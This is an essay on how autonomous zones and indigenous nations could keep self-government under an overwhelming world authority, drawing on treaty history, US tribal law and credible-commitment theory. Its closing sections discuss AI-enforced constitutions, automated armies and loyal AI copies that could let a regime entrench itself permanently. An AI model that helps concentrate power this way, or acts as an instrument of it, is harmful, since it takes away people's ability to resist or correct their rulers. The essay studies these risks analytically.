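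The power to refuse changes also matters. Åland's parliament had a veto, while Hong Kong's legislature did not. But a veto offers little protection if the government can intimidate the people who hold it. In March 1989, Kosovo's assembly met with tanks outside and voted for constitutional changes that gave Serbia control over much of the province's government.

Eight cases are too few to separate so many explanations, especially since democracy, wealth and peaceful neighbours often occur together. The most likely explanation is that autonomy lasts when an elected government would gain little by ending it and would have to break its own law to do so. Outside powers can help create those conditions but have rarely been able to sustain autonomy without them.

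### When nobody is outside

Under a world government, a region would have no foreign state to take its case to an international body, as Austria did for South Tyrol. Another region might complain on its behalf, but that region's own autonomy would depend on the same authority. There would also be no other country to take people in, as Britain did for residents of Hong Kong.

Compensation would also be harder to enforce. If a state refuses to pay an ICSID award, investors can ask courts in other member countries to seize some of its property there. A world authority would have no property in other countries. Its own courts could still order it to compensate a zone, which might discourage it from breaking small promises, but it would pay only if it chose to obey those courts.

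Fear of rebellion might restrain the world's only government less than it restrains existing states. In Siroky and Cuffe's model, foreign support was one of the strongest predictors of separatism, and a region could not receive any if no other state existed.

A veto like Åland's could survive, and it would become much more important. The cases suggest how to write one. The zone's own voters should elect the body that holds the veto, and the common authority should have no power to suspend that body or act in its place, as India's parliament did for Kashmir. If the body ceased to exist, the zone's autonomy should continue until voters elected a new one. The power to interpret the charter should belong to a court whose judges the authority cannot choose alone, since China's power to interpret the Basic Law left Hong Kong's judges unable to protect it. These rules would not stop an authority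 willing to ignore the charter, and making its promises binding is a separate problem.

Autonomous regions would have one advantage in a world with no outside. Foreign enemies have often given governments a reason to control such regions. India pointed to Pakistani-backed militants in Kashmir, which Pakistan also claims, and China accused foreign forces of stirring up Hong Kong. Under a world authority, there would be no rival power to use a zone as a base.

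The authority might fear that people in the zone would secretly build a dangerous weapon or AI system. Åland's demilitarisation suggests a possible bargain, in which the zone gives up certain kinds of research and lets inspectors check that it has complied, and the authority has less reason to interfere in anything else. The zone would still need a way to stop the authority from using the inspections as an excuse to take over its government.

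## Indigenous self-government inside states

Indigenous nations are the closest historical comparison to a protected zone under a world authority. They governed themselves long before more powerful states surrounded them, and afterwards few had a foreign government that would defend them or take them in. In 1877, the Lakota leader Sitting Bull led his followers out of the United States into Canada. Canada let them stay but gave them no land or rations, and hunger forced him to return and surrender in 1881.

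The United States signed hundreds of treaties with such nations, and its judges have disagreed for two centuries about what those treaties are worth.

### Dependent nations

In the late 1820s, Georgia passed laws to abolish the Cherokee government and seize land that federal treaties guaranteed to the tribe. The Cherokee asked the Supreme Court to stop the state, but they could sue there only if they were a foreign state. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that they were a state capable of governing itself but held that they were not a foreign one, so the Court refused to hear the case. He called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" and compared their position to that of a ward with a guardian. In his dissent in *The case of the Cherokee Nation against the State of Georgia*, Justice Smith Thompson argued that a weak nation does not lose its sovereignty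 by accepting a stronger one's protection.

Marshall added that the United States would treat any foreign power's attempt to form a political connection with the tribes as an act of hostility. Earlier generations of Cherokee could bargain with Britain, France and Spain, but their descendants lacked outside allies, partly because the United States would not let them have any.

Georgia then sentenced Samuel Worcester, a missionary from Vermont, to four years of hard labour for living among the Cherokee without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Marshall ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. In his view, the tribes had kept their original right to govern themselves and had lost only the right to deal with other foreign powers. Georgia ignored the ruling and held Worcester until its governor pardoned him the next year. Although the Cherokee had won in court,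 the federal government, their guardian, wanted the same land as Georgia. It obtained a removal treaty from a small Cherokee faction, and in 1838 its soldiers forced most of the nation west. Thousands died.

### Plenary power

Plenary power is the doctrine that Congress has almost unlimited authority over the tribes, including their land, internal affairs and treaties. In 1871, Congress stopped making treaties with tribes and began to govern them by statute, although it promised that existing treaties would stand. In 1885, it gave federal courts power to try serious crimes between tribal members on tribal land. The Supreme Court upheld that law the next year in *United States v. Kagama*. Schulzke (2025) remarks in *The Court's Blush* that some would say the Court created plenary power in that case.

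The judges in *Kagama* rejected the government's main argument, that its power to regulate commerce with the tribes covered such crimes. They reasoned instead that the tribes' weakness gave the federal government a duty to protect them, and that this duty gave it the power it claimed. But they admitted that federal policy had done much to cause that weakness. Klosko's independence condition is about promises, but the same worry applies here, because the government based its claim to authority on a predicament it had helped to create. The judges' last reason was that the federal government "alone can enforce its laws on all the tribes", an argument that any world authority could make about everybody.

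The Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867 seemed to protect the Kiowa and Comanche better. It gave them a veto much like Åland's, since nobody could take any of their shared reservation unless three-quarters of the adult men living there signed. In 1892, federal commissioners collected 456 signatures on an agreement to break up the reservation and open about two million acres to settlers. The federal agent, who was due to receive land under the agreement, certified that the tribes had 562 adult men, which made 456 signatures enough.

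The Interior Department later found 639 men aged twenty-one or over, so the signatures were 23 short. If men aged eighteen or over counted, they were 87 short. The tribes also said interpreters had promised them $2.50 an acre, but the agreement paid about $1. Congress removed the agent's land grant, made other changes without asking the tribes to approve them, and passed the agreement into law in 1900.

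In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to decide whether there had been fraud or too few signatures, because it held that Congress could override the treaty and presumed that Congress had acted in good faith. The judges worried that a binding veto would leave Congress powerless in an emergency, but did not identify one. They said that the tribes could ask Congress to remedy any injury. By then, settlers had been on the land for more than a year. Across the country, tribal land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, largely because of allotment, Congress's policy of dividing reservations into private plots.

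The wording of the treaty was reasonably good. It failed because the stronger party counted the voters and judged whether the count mattered.

### Termination and its reversal

In 1953, the U.S. Congress resolved to end the tribes' special status as soon as possible. Supporters of this policy, known as termination, said it would free Native Americans to live like other citizens. Public Law 280, passed the same year without the tribes' consent, gave several states broad power to prosecute crimes on reservations. Congress went on to end the special status of more than a hundred tribes and bands.

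The Menominee of Wisconsin, who owned a forest and a sawmill, were among the terminated tribes. When termination took effect in 1961, their reservation became an ordinary county that had to raise its own taxes. Their hospital closed, and they began selling lakeside land to outsiders. President Richard Nixon rejected termination in 1970, and Congress restored the tribe in 1973 after years of lobbying by Menominee campaigners. A 1975 law let tribes take over federal programmes such as schools and clinics.

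The Menominee recovered their status through voice, and quickly by the standards of such disputes. But Congress needed only an ordinary statute to terminate that status and another to restore it, so a later Congress could terminate it again in the same way.

### McGirt and its limits

In the 1830s, the United States promised the Muscogee, or Creek, Nation a permanent home in what is now Oklahoma in exchange for its land in the East. An 1856 treaty promised that no state would ever include that home. Congress later divided the land into private plots and abolished the Creek courts, and in 1907 it made Oklahoma a state. For more than a century afterward, Oklahoma prosecuted Creek people there as though the reservation no longer existed.

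In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Creek reservation still existed for the purposes of federal criminal law. Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole citizen, had argued that Oklahoma had no right to try him for sexual offences committed there. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, accepted that Congress may break its treaties, but held that if it wants to abolish a reservation, "it must say so", and that it had never done so in its dealings with the Creek. He also reasoned that Oklahoma could not abolish the reservation by ignoring it, nor could judges abolish it to spare Congress embarrassment. Oklahoma's courts soon applied the same reasoning to neighbouring nations. SCOTUSblog puts the combined area at about 19 million acres. Roughly two million people live there, most of them not Native American.

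Two years later, after Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a different five-justice majority of the U.S. Supreme Court limited the consequences of *McGirt*. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), it ruled that states may prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on reservations unless federal law or tribal self-government prevents it. The majority held that a reservation is part of the surrounding state and that the Court had long since abandoned *Worcester*'s contrary view. It was responding to a real problem, as federal prosecutors were opening fewer than a third of the felony cases referred to them in eastern Oklahoma. Victor Castro-Huerta had severely neglected his five-year-old Cherokee stepdaughter, and because of *McGirt* he exchanged a 35-year state sentence for seven years in a federal plea deal.

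The Supreme Court treated Congress's silence differently in the two cases. It held in *McGirt* that the reservation survived because Congress had not clearly abolished it, and in *Castro-Huerta* that the state had power because Congress had not clearly kept it out.

Oklahoma has since tried to confine *McGirt* to criminal law. Trevillion and McBride's *Reservation Realities* describes the case of Alicia Stroble, a Muscogee citizen who lives on the reservation and works for her nation. In July 2025, Oklahoma's Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the state could tax her income, and in April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal. The state's tax commission had estimated that exempting people like her would cost more than $72 million a year. Oklahoma's governor cited the state court's ruling when he enforced hunting regulations against tribal citizens. The state's attorney general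 declared this enforcement unlawful, and in June 2026 a federal judge let the tribes' lawsuits against it go ahead.

Other disputes are still open. A federal appeals court was due to hear arguments on 17 November 2026 about the status of the Osage reservation and the Muscogee Nation's authority over citizens of other tribes (Pablo, 2026, *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases*). In October, a court ruled 2–1 against the Pawnee Nation in a dispute over environmental authority on tribal land (Wild, 2026, *Court Upholds Environmental Protection Agency's Authority Over Tribal Lands in Oklahoma*). In December, Pablo (2026, *Oklahoma officials praise, while tribal leaders pan consultation provisions*) reported that tribal leaders were also condemning a new law that speeds up permits for energy projects and limits consultation with tribes.

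### What a cancellable right is worth

The Creek gained a great deal from a right that Congress could have cancelled at any time, partly because nobody else could cancel it. *United States–Muscogee (Creek) Nation Treaty* (2020), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that judges as well as Congress had broken promises to tribes. Under *McGirt*, neither judges nor states may end a reservation.

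Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each independently have an even chance of wanting to abolish a reservation. If all three must agree, the reservation has a seven in eight chance of surviving. If any one of them could abolish it alone, its chance would be one in eight. Congress also often fails to act at all, and when it does act, it must do so openly. Because of this requirement, some rights survived even termination. In 1968, the Supreme Court held that the Menominee could still hunt and fish on their former reservation because Congress had never clearly taken those rights away.

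People also come to depend on a right while it lasts. According to KGOU's *6 years post-McGirt ruling, Choctaw court system managing caseload expanded by 1,000%* (2026), the Choctaw courts now handle far more cases than before *McGirt*. If Congress abolished the reservation, someone else would have to take over that work, which gives the Choctaw bargaining power. They can also seek allies through elections. Pablo's *Sovereignty at the ballot* (2026) describes electoral politics as one way Oklahoma's tribal nations defend their sovereignty.

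A government can also end up paying heavily for a broken promise. In 1980, the Supreme Court weakened the presumption of good faith from *Lone Wolf* and upheld an award of about $105 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which the government had taken in 1877. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land back, and with interest the fund has grown to well over a billion dollars.

These protections exist because power in the United States is divided. Judges can hold officials to a statute that Congress has not repealed, and a state's attorney general can contradict its governor. If one ruler or machine made every decision for a world authority, cancelling a right might be as easy as granting it.

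Two justices would abolish Congress's plenary power over tribes. When the Supreme Court refused in November 2025 to reconsider *Kagama*, Gorsuch (2025) dissented in *Veneno v. United States*, joined by Clarence Thomas. Gorsuch argued that Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists, and that none of them covers the internal affairs of tribes. On his reading, the commerce power lets Congress regulate only dealings with tribes, and the power over federal territories does not extend to tribal land inside a state. He thought the European doctrine of discovery settled at most which European power could deal with a tribe. The only remaining basis for plenary power, he argued, was the old belief that the tribes were inferior. He wrote that if the federal government wants a part in tribal justice, it can go back to making treaties.

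A treaty would restore the power to say no, which the Kiowa and Comanche lost. But ending Congress's plenary power could also harm tribes, since Congress has used it to pass laws they wanted, including the one that restored federal recognition of the Menominee. The blog Turtle Talk warns that Thomas probably has different aims from Gorsuch and has attacked tribal sovereignty as well as Congress's powers. If Congress lost authority and the tribes gained none, the states could benefit.

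### Members against their own nation

A self-governing nation decides who belongs to it, and its decisions can hurt people who want to belong. Julia Martinez, a member of Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico, married a Navajo man. A 1939 rule granted membership to the children of men who married outsiders, but not to the children of women who did. Her children grew up in the Pueblo and spoke its language, yet they could not vote there or inherit her home, and they had no right to remain after she died.

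Martinez sued under a 1968 law that required tribal governments to give people equal protection. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could not hear her case, because Congress had authorised them to enforce that law only for people in detention. Martinez therefore had a right against her tribe that no outside court could enforce.

The right to leave, which is important in cases like *Yoder*, could not help the Martinez children, because they wanted to stay. Defenders of the ruling reply that a court able to rewrite a nation's membership rules could change what the nation is, and that federal courts belonged to a government that had recently tried to abolish tribes. This is a serious reason for restraint, but it is weaker when the rule is fairly new, and the Pueblo had considered such families case by case before 1939. Its members voted to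 change the rule in 2012, more than thirty years after Martinez lost. A charter for a protected zone could avoid some of this harm by letting the zone choose its members while guaranteeing that anyone who grew up there could keep their home.

The Muscogee Nation has a similar dispute with the descendants of people its citizens enslaved. An 1866 treaty promised citizenship to the freed people and their descendants, and in July 2025 the nation's supreme court ruled in favour of two of them. Law360's *Muscogee Chief Says Court Can't Grant Freedmen Citizenship* reports that the principal chief has asked a federal court to dismiss a further challenge, arguing that citizenship would require a constitutional amendment and legislation. His position is awkward because the majority in *McGirt* cited the same treaty as evidence that the Creek had been promised a permanent home.

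### Nunavut, Guna Yala and North Sentinel

Canada created the northern territory of Nunavut in 1999. It has a public government, meaning adult citizens who live there can vote whatever their ancestry. Inuit have the most influence because they are about 84% of its roughly 37,000 people. Under a separate agreement of 1993, Inuit received about 350,000 square kilometres of land and more than C$1.1 billion, and gave up their aboriginal title to the rest. If many southerners moved north to work in mines, Inuit might lose control of the government, but they would still own the land.

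Canada's constitution protects Nunavut's land agreement, but Parliament could change the territorial government by ordinary law. The territory also depends on Ottawa for most of its budget. In 2006, the organisation that represents Inuit under the agreement sued the federal government for failing to carry it out, and the government settled for C$255.5 million in 2015.

The Guna, who live on Panama's Caribbean coast, won their autonomy by rebelling. Panamanian police had tried to suppress their dress and ceremonies, and in February 1925 Guna fighters attacked the police and declared independence. An American warship arrived, and an American diplomat helped negotiate a settlement on board. The Guna accepted Panama's sovereignty, and Panama agreed to respect their customs. Later laws recognised their territory, now called Guna Yala, where the Guna General Congress governs and outsiders cannot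 own land. The revolt showed that direct rule would be difficult to impose, but the Guna were also fortunate that a stronger foreign power wanted a settlement.

North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, has perhaps 50 to 200 inhabitants, who usually drive visitors away with arrows. India claims the island but does not govern the people on it, and it did not prosecute the islanders who killed an American missionary in 2018. It bans outsiders from approaching, and in 2025 the police arrested another American who had landed there.

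India has good medical reasons for the ban. Diseases brought by outsiders devastated other peoples in the Andaman Islands, and the Sentinelese may have little immunity to them. But the ban also leaves the islanders without the schooling, news or money they would need to live elsewhere, so they lack almost everything that would make Ruth's right to leave effective. Visiting them to tell them about the outside world could expose them to fatal diseases. They appear to have chosen isolation, though they cannot have known much about the alternatives. Their autonomy is more complete than Nunavut's in daily life but much less secure, because they have no institution that could object if India lifted the ban.

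### The UN Declaration

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007 by 144 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it but later endorsed it. Article 3 recognises indigenous peoples' right to self-determination, and Article 4 gives them autonomy in their internal and local affairs, along with ways to pay for it. Article 19 requires states to consult them to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws that may affect them. Article 37 gives them the right to have states honour and enforce treaties with them, which is hard to reconcile with *Lone Wolf*.

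Article 46 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples limits the rights it grants by ruling out any action that would break up an independent state or impair its political unity. Several African governments had refused to support the text without stronger protection against secession. The Declaration therefore offers self-determination mainly as voice and autonomy, with no general right to secede. It is not a treaty, and no court enforces it directly, but campaigners and judges use it and some legislatures have written it into law.

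Under a world state, Article 46 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples would protect the unity of the only existing state. Indigenous peoples could still demand autonomy under Article 4, but the authority they demanded it from would also decide how far Article 46 limited that demand.

### Nations older than the state

Many indigenous people object to the idea of a protected zone if it means land where a state allows them to govern themselves. Their nations governed themselves before the state existed, so they deny that the state could have granted them that right. Fletcher (2026), in *Restoring Inaawendewin to the Trust Relationship*, explains that the American duty to protect tribes comes from treaties and other agreements, and that the United States largely ignored this duty. He contrasts this with *inaawendewin*, an Anishinaabe principle of accountability between those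 who depend on each other. Brett (2025), in *Domination Chronicles*, describes plenary power as a way to turn nations' "original free existence" into dependence, and warns against mistaking weaknesses in the doctrine for liberation. The Dene political scientist Glen Coulthard argued in *Red Skin, White Masks* (2014) that when a state recognises indigenous rights on its own terms, it keeps control over what those rights mean.

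Some nations have acted on this view. In 1923, the Cayuga chief Deskaheh went to Geneva to ask the League of Nations to hear the Six Nations' case against Canada. Britain helped keep the case off the agenda, so the League never considered it, although it had earlier settled Åland's future. In 2010, a Haudenosaunee lacrosse team missed the world championship in England because Britain would not accept its members' Haudenosaunee passports and they refused to travel on American or Canadian ones.

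The objection matters in practice because a zone created by a charter has only the powers the charter gives it, whereas a nation with original authority keeps every power it has not given up. The common authority would also have to negotiate changes with such a nation and could not simply amend a charter. But the Cherokee still lost their land after the Supreme Court recognized their original authority in *Worcester*.

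Under a world authority, countries such as Japan and Kenya would be in a similar position to the Cherokee, since they too had governed themselves before it existed. They could reasonably object to a charter that described their self-government as a gift. Indigenous nations inside them might prefer to deal with the world authority directly, as Deskaheh tried to deal with the League. A distant government may be less hostile than a neighbour who wants the land, which is partly why Gorsuch thought tribal rights should not depend on the states. But the Cherokee had hoped the federal government would protect them from Georgia, and it did not.

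## Making exit and autonomy rights binding on an overwhelming power

The Cherokee had treaties and a favourable Supreme Court ruling, but nobody could make the United States honour them. Thomas Hobbes had explained the difficulty in the chapter *Of Civil Laws* in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that a sovereign is not subject to its own laws, because it can repeal any law that troubles it. A ruler who makes a promise only to himself has not limited his power, because "he that can bind, can release".

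Hobbes thought a promise to subjects was no better. If they accuse the sovereign of breaking it and the sovereign denies this, no judge has authority over both, and they can only fight. In the chapter *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, he wrote that covenants are "but words and breath" without force behind them, and the sovereign controls the force. He also thought that when a conqueror lets a province keep its old laws, they become the conqueror's laws, since they last only as long as he allows. A protected zone under a world authority would be in the same position, and it would lack the outside guarantors who have sometimes helped autonomous regions.

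This did not worry Hobbes much, because he thought a sovereign drew his strength from the vigour of his subjects and so gained nothing by weakening them. That would be little comfort under an authority that relied on machines rather than on its subjects.

### Why a ruler cannot sell a promise

In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu asked why rulers and subjects do not solve this problem by bargaining. Ronald Coase's theorem holds that people who can make and enforce contracts at no cost will agree on an efficient arrangement, whoever starts with more power. Suppose a country's farmers produce 100 and their ruler takes 40. If they could trust him to take only 60, they would dig canals and produce 150, which would leave him 20 better off and them 30 better off. But once the canals existed, he could take 100 and leave them with 50, less than the 60 they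 keep now, so they do not dig.

The ruler might instead hand power to the farmers in return for a pension of 60 a year. Once in power, the farmers would have no reason to keep paying him. Acemoglu argues that whoever holds power cannot bind their own future use of it, because nobody above them can enforce the contract.

In a laboratory experiment for *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas found that players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if one side had more of these than the other. But the rules of the experiment enforced the players' commitments, and politics has no equivalent outside enforcer.

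Rulers have most reason to bind themselves when they need something from the other side. A government that grants autonomy while it is weak may revoke that autonomy once it recovers. The best time to bind a world authority would therefore be before it became overwhelming, while it still needed other powers' consent to be created.

### England after 1688

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) gives the standard example of a government that learned to make credible commitments. A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it would be impossible or would harm whoever made it. England's early Stuart kings could not make one. In 1617, James I forced London's wealthy to lend him about £100,000 for a year at 10%. He then paid the interest but kept the principal, which the lenders did not get back until 1628.

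A king who expected to borrow again had a reason to repay. But wars were expensive, and a king who might lose his throne next year cared little about loans he could raise in ten years. Kings also broke their promises to lenders when they found someone else to borrow from. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants could lend him more.

After Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan. Parliament could check how the government had spent its money, and the king could no longer dismiss judges who displeased him. In return, Parliament voted enough revenue for William to fight a major war against France, so he had less reason to break the rules. Parliament could also credibly threaten to remove a king, because its supporters had already removed two. Government debt rose from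 about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, which North and Weingast take as evidence that lenders trusted the new arrangement.

They also ask why Parliament did not start seizing property itself. One reason is that a seizure now needed the cooperation of the Crown, Parliament and the courts. Another is that nobody had the staff to seize property, because in 1641 Parliament had destroyed the central administration that enforced royal decrees. Many people would have opposed rebuilding it.

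Other historians have questioned the evidence from lending. Sussman and Yafeh, in *Constitutions and Commitment*, a later paper with the same main title, found that the extra interest lenders demanded for the risk of British debt stayed high after 1688 and rose for some decades. Rates also rose and fell with wars and political unrest. Gary Cox, in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012), argues that 1688 was a turning point but credits different reforms. The government clearly borrowed far more than before, but lenders seem to have taken decades to regard it as safe.

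The English case is discouraging for people who would live under a world authority. North and Weingast doubt that the earlier revolt against Charles I would have succeeded if he had commanded a standing army. James II had one in 1688, but William landed with about 15,000 troops from the Netherlands, and some of James's own officers deserted to him. A world authority with an automated army would have no foreign invaders to fear, and its soldiers might be unable to desert.

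### When keeping a promise pays

Sometimes a ruler will keep a promise that nobody can enforce. Suppose a world authority could seize a zone and gain 100 once, or leave it alone and gain 10 from trade with it in every later year. Gains in the future are worth less to the authority than gains now. With a discount factor of 0.95, something worth 1 next year is worth 0.95 today, and the year after that 0.95², or about 0.90. The whole future of cooperation is then worth:

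10 × 0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 190

This is more than 100, so the authority leaves the zone alone. Now suppose the authority's machines learn to make nearly everything the zone sells, and the zone's yearly value falls to 1. The future is then worth only 19, so the authority gains by seizing the zone, even though neither its character nor the wording of its promise has changed.

An emergency can have the same effect. At 10 a year, the promise holds only if the authority's discount factor is at least about 0.91. An authority that feared it would not survive a rebellion might, much like England's kings in wartime, care so little about later years that its discount factor fell below this level.

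A ruler that expected to last for thousands of years might be far more patient. With a discount factor of 0.995, even a zone worth 1 a year has a future value of 199, so the promise holds again. But a patient ruler also places more value on future income from the zone's land. If it could earn 2 a year by running the land itself, seizing the zone would be worth 100 at once and another 398 later. Patience therefore protects a zone only if the authority gains about as much from leaving it free as it would from running the land.

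The calculation leaves out morality. A decent authority might keep its word even when it would gain by breaking it, but zones would want protection in case a later authority did not.

### Dividing control of the army

One remedy is to divide control of armed force so that no single person or body holds all of it. Hobbes thought this was a mistake, because whoever commands the army is the real sovereign, and people who think the command is divided will eventually fight over it. He blamed the English Civil War on the belief that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared power. The quarrel between the king and Parliament over the militia, just before the war began in 1642, gives his view some support.

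After 1689, the English king and Parliament shared control of the army for generations. The Bill of Rights of that year barred the king from keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Parliament also began to pass the law on army discipline for only about a year at a time, so the king commanded the troops but needed Parliament's regular agreement to keep them in order.

A world authority could copy this by requiring two separately elected bodies to approve any use of force against a zone. Its machines could require codes from both bodies before moving. The arrangement would fail if one party won control of both bodies, or if somebody built machines that needed no codes.

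It could also keep several separate forces. If there were three of equal strength, any two could stop the third from attacking a zone, but they could also agree to divide the territory it protected. The balance would be fragile while technology was advancing quickly, because one important invention might let a single force defeat the others. A force that answered only to the zones and could hold off all the others would make the zones much safer, but would also make them an independent power.

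### Vetoes held by zones

A zone without an army could still have a veto over changes to its charter, as Åland does over its autonomy law. But the authority might try to control whoever held the veto. Hobbes observed that anyone with the right to dissolve a parliament can control it. In the 1680s, the English Crown gave new charters to many of the boroughs that elected members of Parliament. According to North and Weingast, only one of the 104 members those boroughs returned belonged to the Whig opposition.

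Zones might ask for a veto over all common laws, since a law on energy or shipping could hurt them as much as a change to their charters. Poland's history shows how such a veto can paralyze a legislature and serve outside interests. From the seventeenth century, a single member of its parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. During the reign of Augustus III, from the 1730s to 1763, only one session passed any laws. Foreign governments bribed members to use the veto, and Russia and Prussia agreed to defend it because it kept Poland weak. A world authority would have no foreign rivals to do this, but it could bribe one zone to block a law that limited its own power.

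A veto limited to charter changes avoids this kind of paralysis, but the authority could still hurt a zone without touching its charter. It might raise electricity prices or delay medicine shipments until the zone agreed to a change. A zone that produced its own food and electricity would be harder to pressure, so grain stores might protect its veto better than additional charter provisions.

### Clauses that nobody may amend

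Some constitutions forbid amendments to certain rules. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids any amendment, even one passed unanimously, that would affect the country's division into states, the principle that the states take part in making laws, or other basic principles such as human dignity and democracy. Germany's Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that violates the article.

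But the article protects the existence of states in general, not the survival of any particular state. In 1952, three states in the south-west merged into what is now Baden-Württemberg, although most voters in one of them, Baden, had opposed the merger. A clause guaranteeing that protected zones will always exist could likewise leave each individual zone unprotected, so the people in each zone would want its name and borders in the text.

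People can also get around an unamendable clause by interpretation. Hobbes warned in *Of Civil Laws* that a crafty interpreter can become the legislator. Honduras's constitution bans presidents from seeking another term and forbids amending the ban. In 2015, Supreme Court judges declared the ban inapplicable, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term two years later.

Another way around constitutional limits is to replace the whole constitution. Germany's Basic Law provides for this in Article 146, under which it ceases to apply when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. Lawyers disagree about whether the limits in Article 79(3) would bind the drafters of the new one.

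Lastly, a government may ignore the clause. The Enabling Act of March 1933 let Hitler's cabinet pass laws that departed from the constitution, as long as they didn't abolish either house of parliament. In February 1934, the cabinet abolished the upper house, which represented Germany's states. By then it had banned every party except the Nazis and taken control of the state governments, so nobody was in a position to object.

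### Citizens and officials who refuse

When no higher power can enforce a government's constitution, its citizens may be able to. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler who would fall if everyone resisted can survive if only some people do, so he can rob one group and share the proceeds with another. Suppose he takes 30 from northerners and gives 10 to southerners. The southerners gain by staying quiet until he takes from them too, and by then the northerners have no reason to help them.

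Similarly, in England, James II's supporters had not stopped him from shutting the Whigs out of power. When he then turned on those supporters, they joined the Whigs and helped remove him.

Weingast argues that limits on a government last when it is in officials' own interest to respect them. Citizens can create that interest by agreeing in advance on which acts they will all resist. This is difficult because different groups suffer from different abuses. A charter can help by describing a breach that everyone will recognise. If it said that no armed officer could enter the zone without a warrant from the zone's court, people in other zones would know at once when the authority had broken it. With a clause such as "The authority shall respect the zone's way of life", they would argue about what the words meant.

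Suppose the earlier example had 20 zones, each worth only 1 a year to the authority, and all of them agreed to stop cooperating if it seized any one. Seizing one zone would gain the authority 100 but lose it 380 (20 × 19), so it would have no reason to do so. But seizing all 20 together would gain it 2,000 for the same loss. If each zone were still worth 10 a year, the loss would be 3,800, which is more than the authority would gain even by seizing them all. Such an agreement can therefore stop an authority from seizing weak zones one by one, but it cannot protect people whose cooperation is worth very little from being seized all at once.

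Officials can also coordinate. Dragu and Polborn argue that laws can restrain a ruler by shaping what administrators expect each other to do. An official who alone refuses to evict a family may lose her job, but a ruler would struggle to dismiss the whole department. If all the officials know that the law forbids the eviction, and know that their colleagues know it too, each can refuse with more confidence that the others will also refuse. On this account, publicising the law is useful even if no court will enforce it.

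This could protect even a poor zone, but only while the ruler needed human officials.

### A threat held by the zone

A zone might deter an attack by keeping the means to seriously damage the authority. Suppose the authority could gain 100 by invading, and the zone could do 500 in damage. If the authority thought there was a 30% chance that the zone would carry out the threat, the expected damage would be 150, which is more than the possible gain.

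The zone's residents might not want to carry out the threat, since retaliation could get them killed without winning back their home. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI could solve this problem by letting people commit irrevocably to retaliating, even if doing so would harm them greatly. But a device that no one can stop from retaliating is also dangerous after a false alarm. If 100 zones each had such a device, and each device had an independent 0.1% chance a year of going off by accident, the chance of at least one accident would be about 9.5% a year. Zones could also use their weapons for blackmail, and an authority that inspected communities for dangerous weapons would probably not exempt these.

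A safer deterrent would make the zone less worth taking. During the Cold War, Switzerland placed explosives in many of its bridges and tunnels so that it could deny them to an invader. If a zone could disable its factories and so cut the authority's gain from 100 to 15, even a future worth 19 would be enough to protect it. This threatens nobody outside, but it deters only an authority that wants the factories, not one that wants the land or objects to how people in the zone live.

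### Machines that keep a constitution

All these remedies eventually depend on people, who may give in, sell out or die. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could make an institution far more stable. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The founders record their rules in detail, along with AI systems that understand what they meant.
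2. The institution stores identical copies in many places, compares them regularly and repairs any that have changed.
3. When a new question arises, it can restart an original copy and ask how the rule applies, to check that later systems have not drifted.
4. It keeps enough economic and military power to survive disasters and stop rivals from overthrowing it.

They conclude that such an institution could probably pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. This assumes people can build AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend. The argument is about what is possible, and applies to a cruel constitution as well as a good one.

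Hobbes's ruler can release himself from a promise because his soldiers obey him even when he breaks it. If the soldiers were machines built to follow a charter, they could refuse every unlawful order to enter a zone, whatever the ruler offered or threatened. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how two countries could build a treaty into their automated armies in a way that each could check, or set up independent "treaty bots" to enforce it. Forethought's nightwatchmen would play a similar role on space probes.

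Two armed countries each have something to offer the other, but a small zone has very little to offer a world authority. The zone would therefore need its protection built in when the authority was founded, or when it first automated its forces. After that, the zone would have to rely on the authority's generosity.

The same technology could also put people entirely at a ruler's mercy. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a regime could save one perfectly loyal AI system and keep replacing its workforce with copies of it. Human soldiers can't be relied on to uphold a constitution or to obey a tyrant, but machines might do either reliably.

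### Who writes the rules and who interprets them

If machines enforced a charter against the government, the highest authority would no longer be the government but anyone who could rewrite the machines' instructions. Hobbes would have said that sovereignty had merely passed to them, which is a strong objection to the hope that technology can end politics.

McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, describe how the United States government tried to influence the values of AI systems through executive orders, purchasing rules and action by its agencies. They regard the documents that set out a model's values as the point of greatest influence over it, and argue that regulating what those documents contain conflicts with the constitutional right to free speech. That right can protect a company from the government, but it would be of little use if the government wrote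 the documents for its own AI systems.

The zones could help write the original rules, and each could then hold one of the keys needed to change them. If there were ten keys and any change required eight, any three zones could block a change. The authority could still force one through by bribing or frightening eight zones, but that would be difficult.

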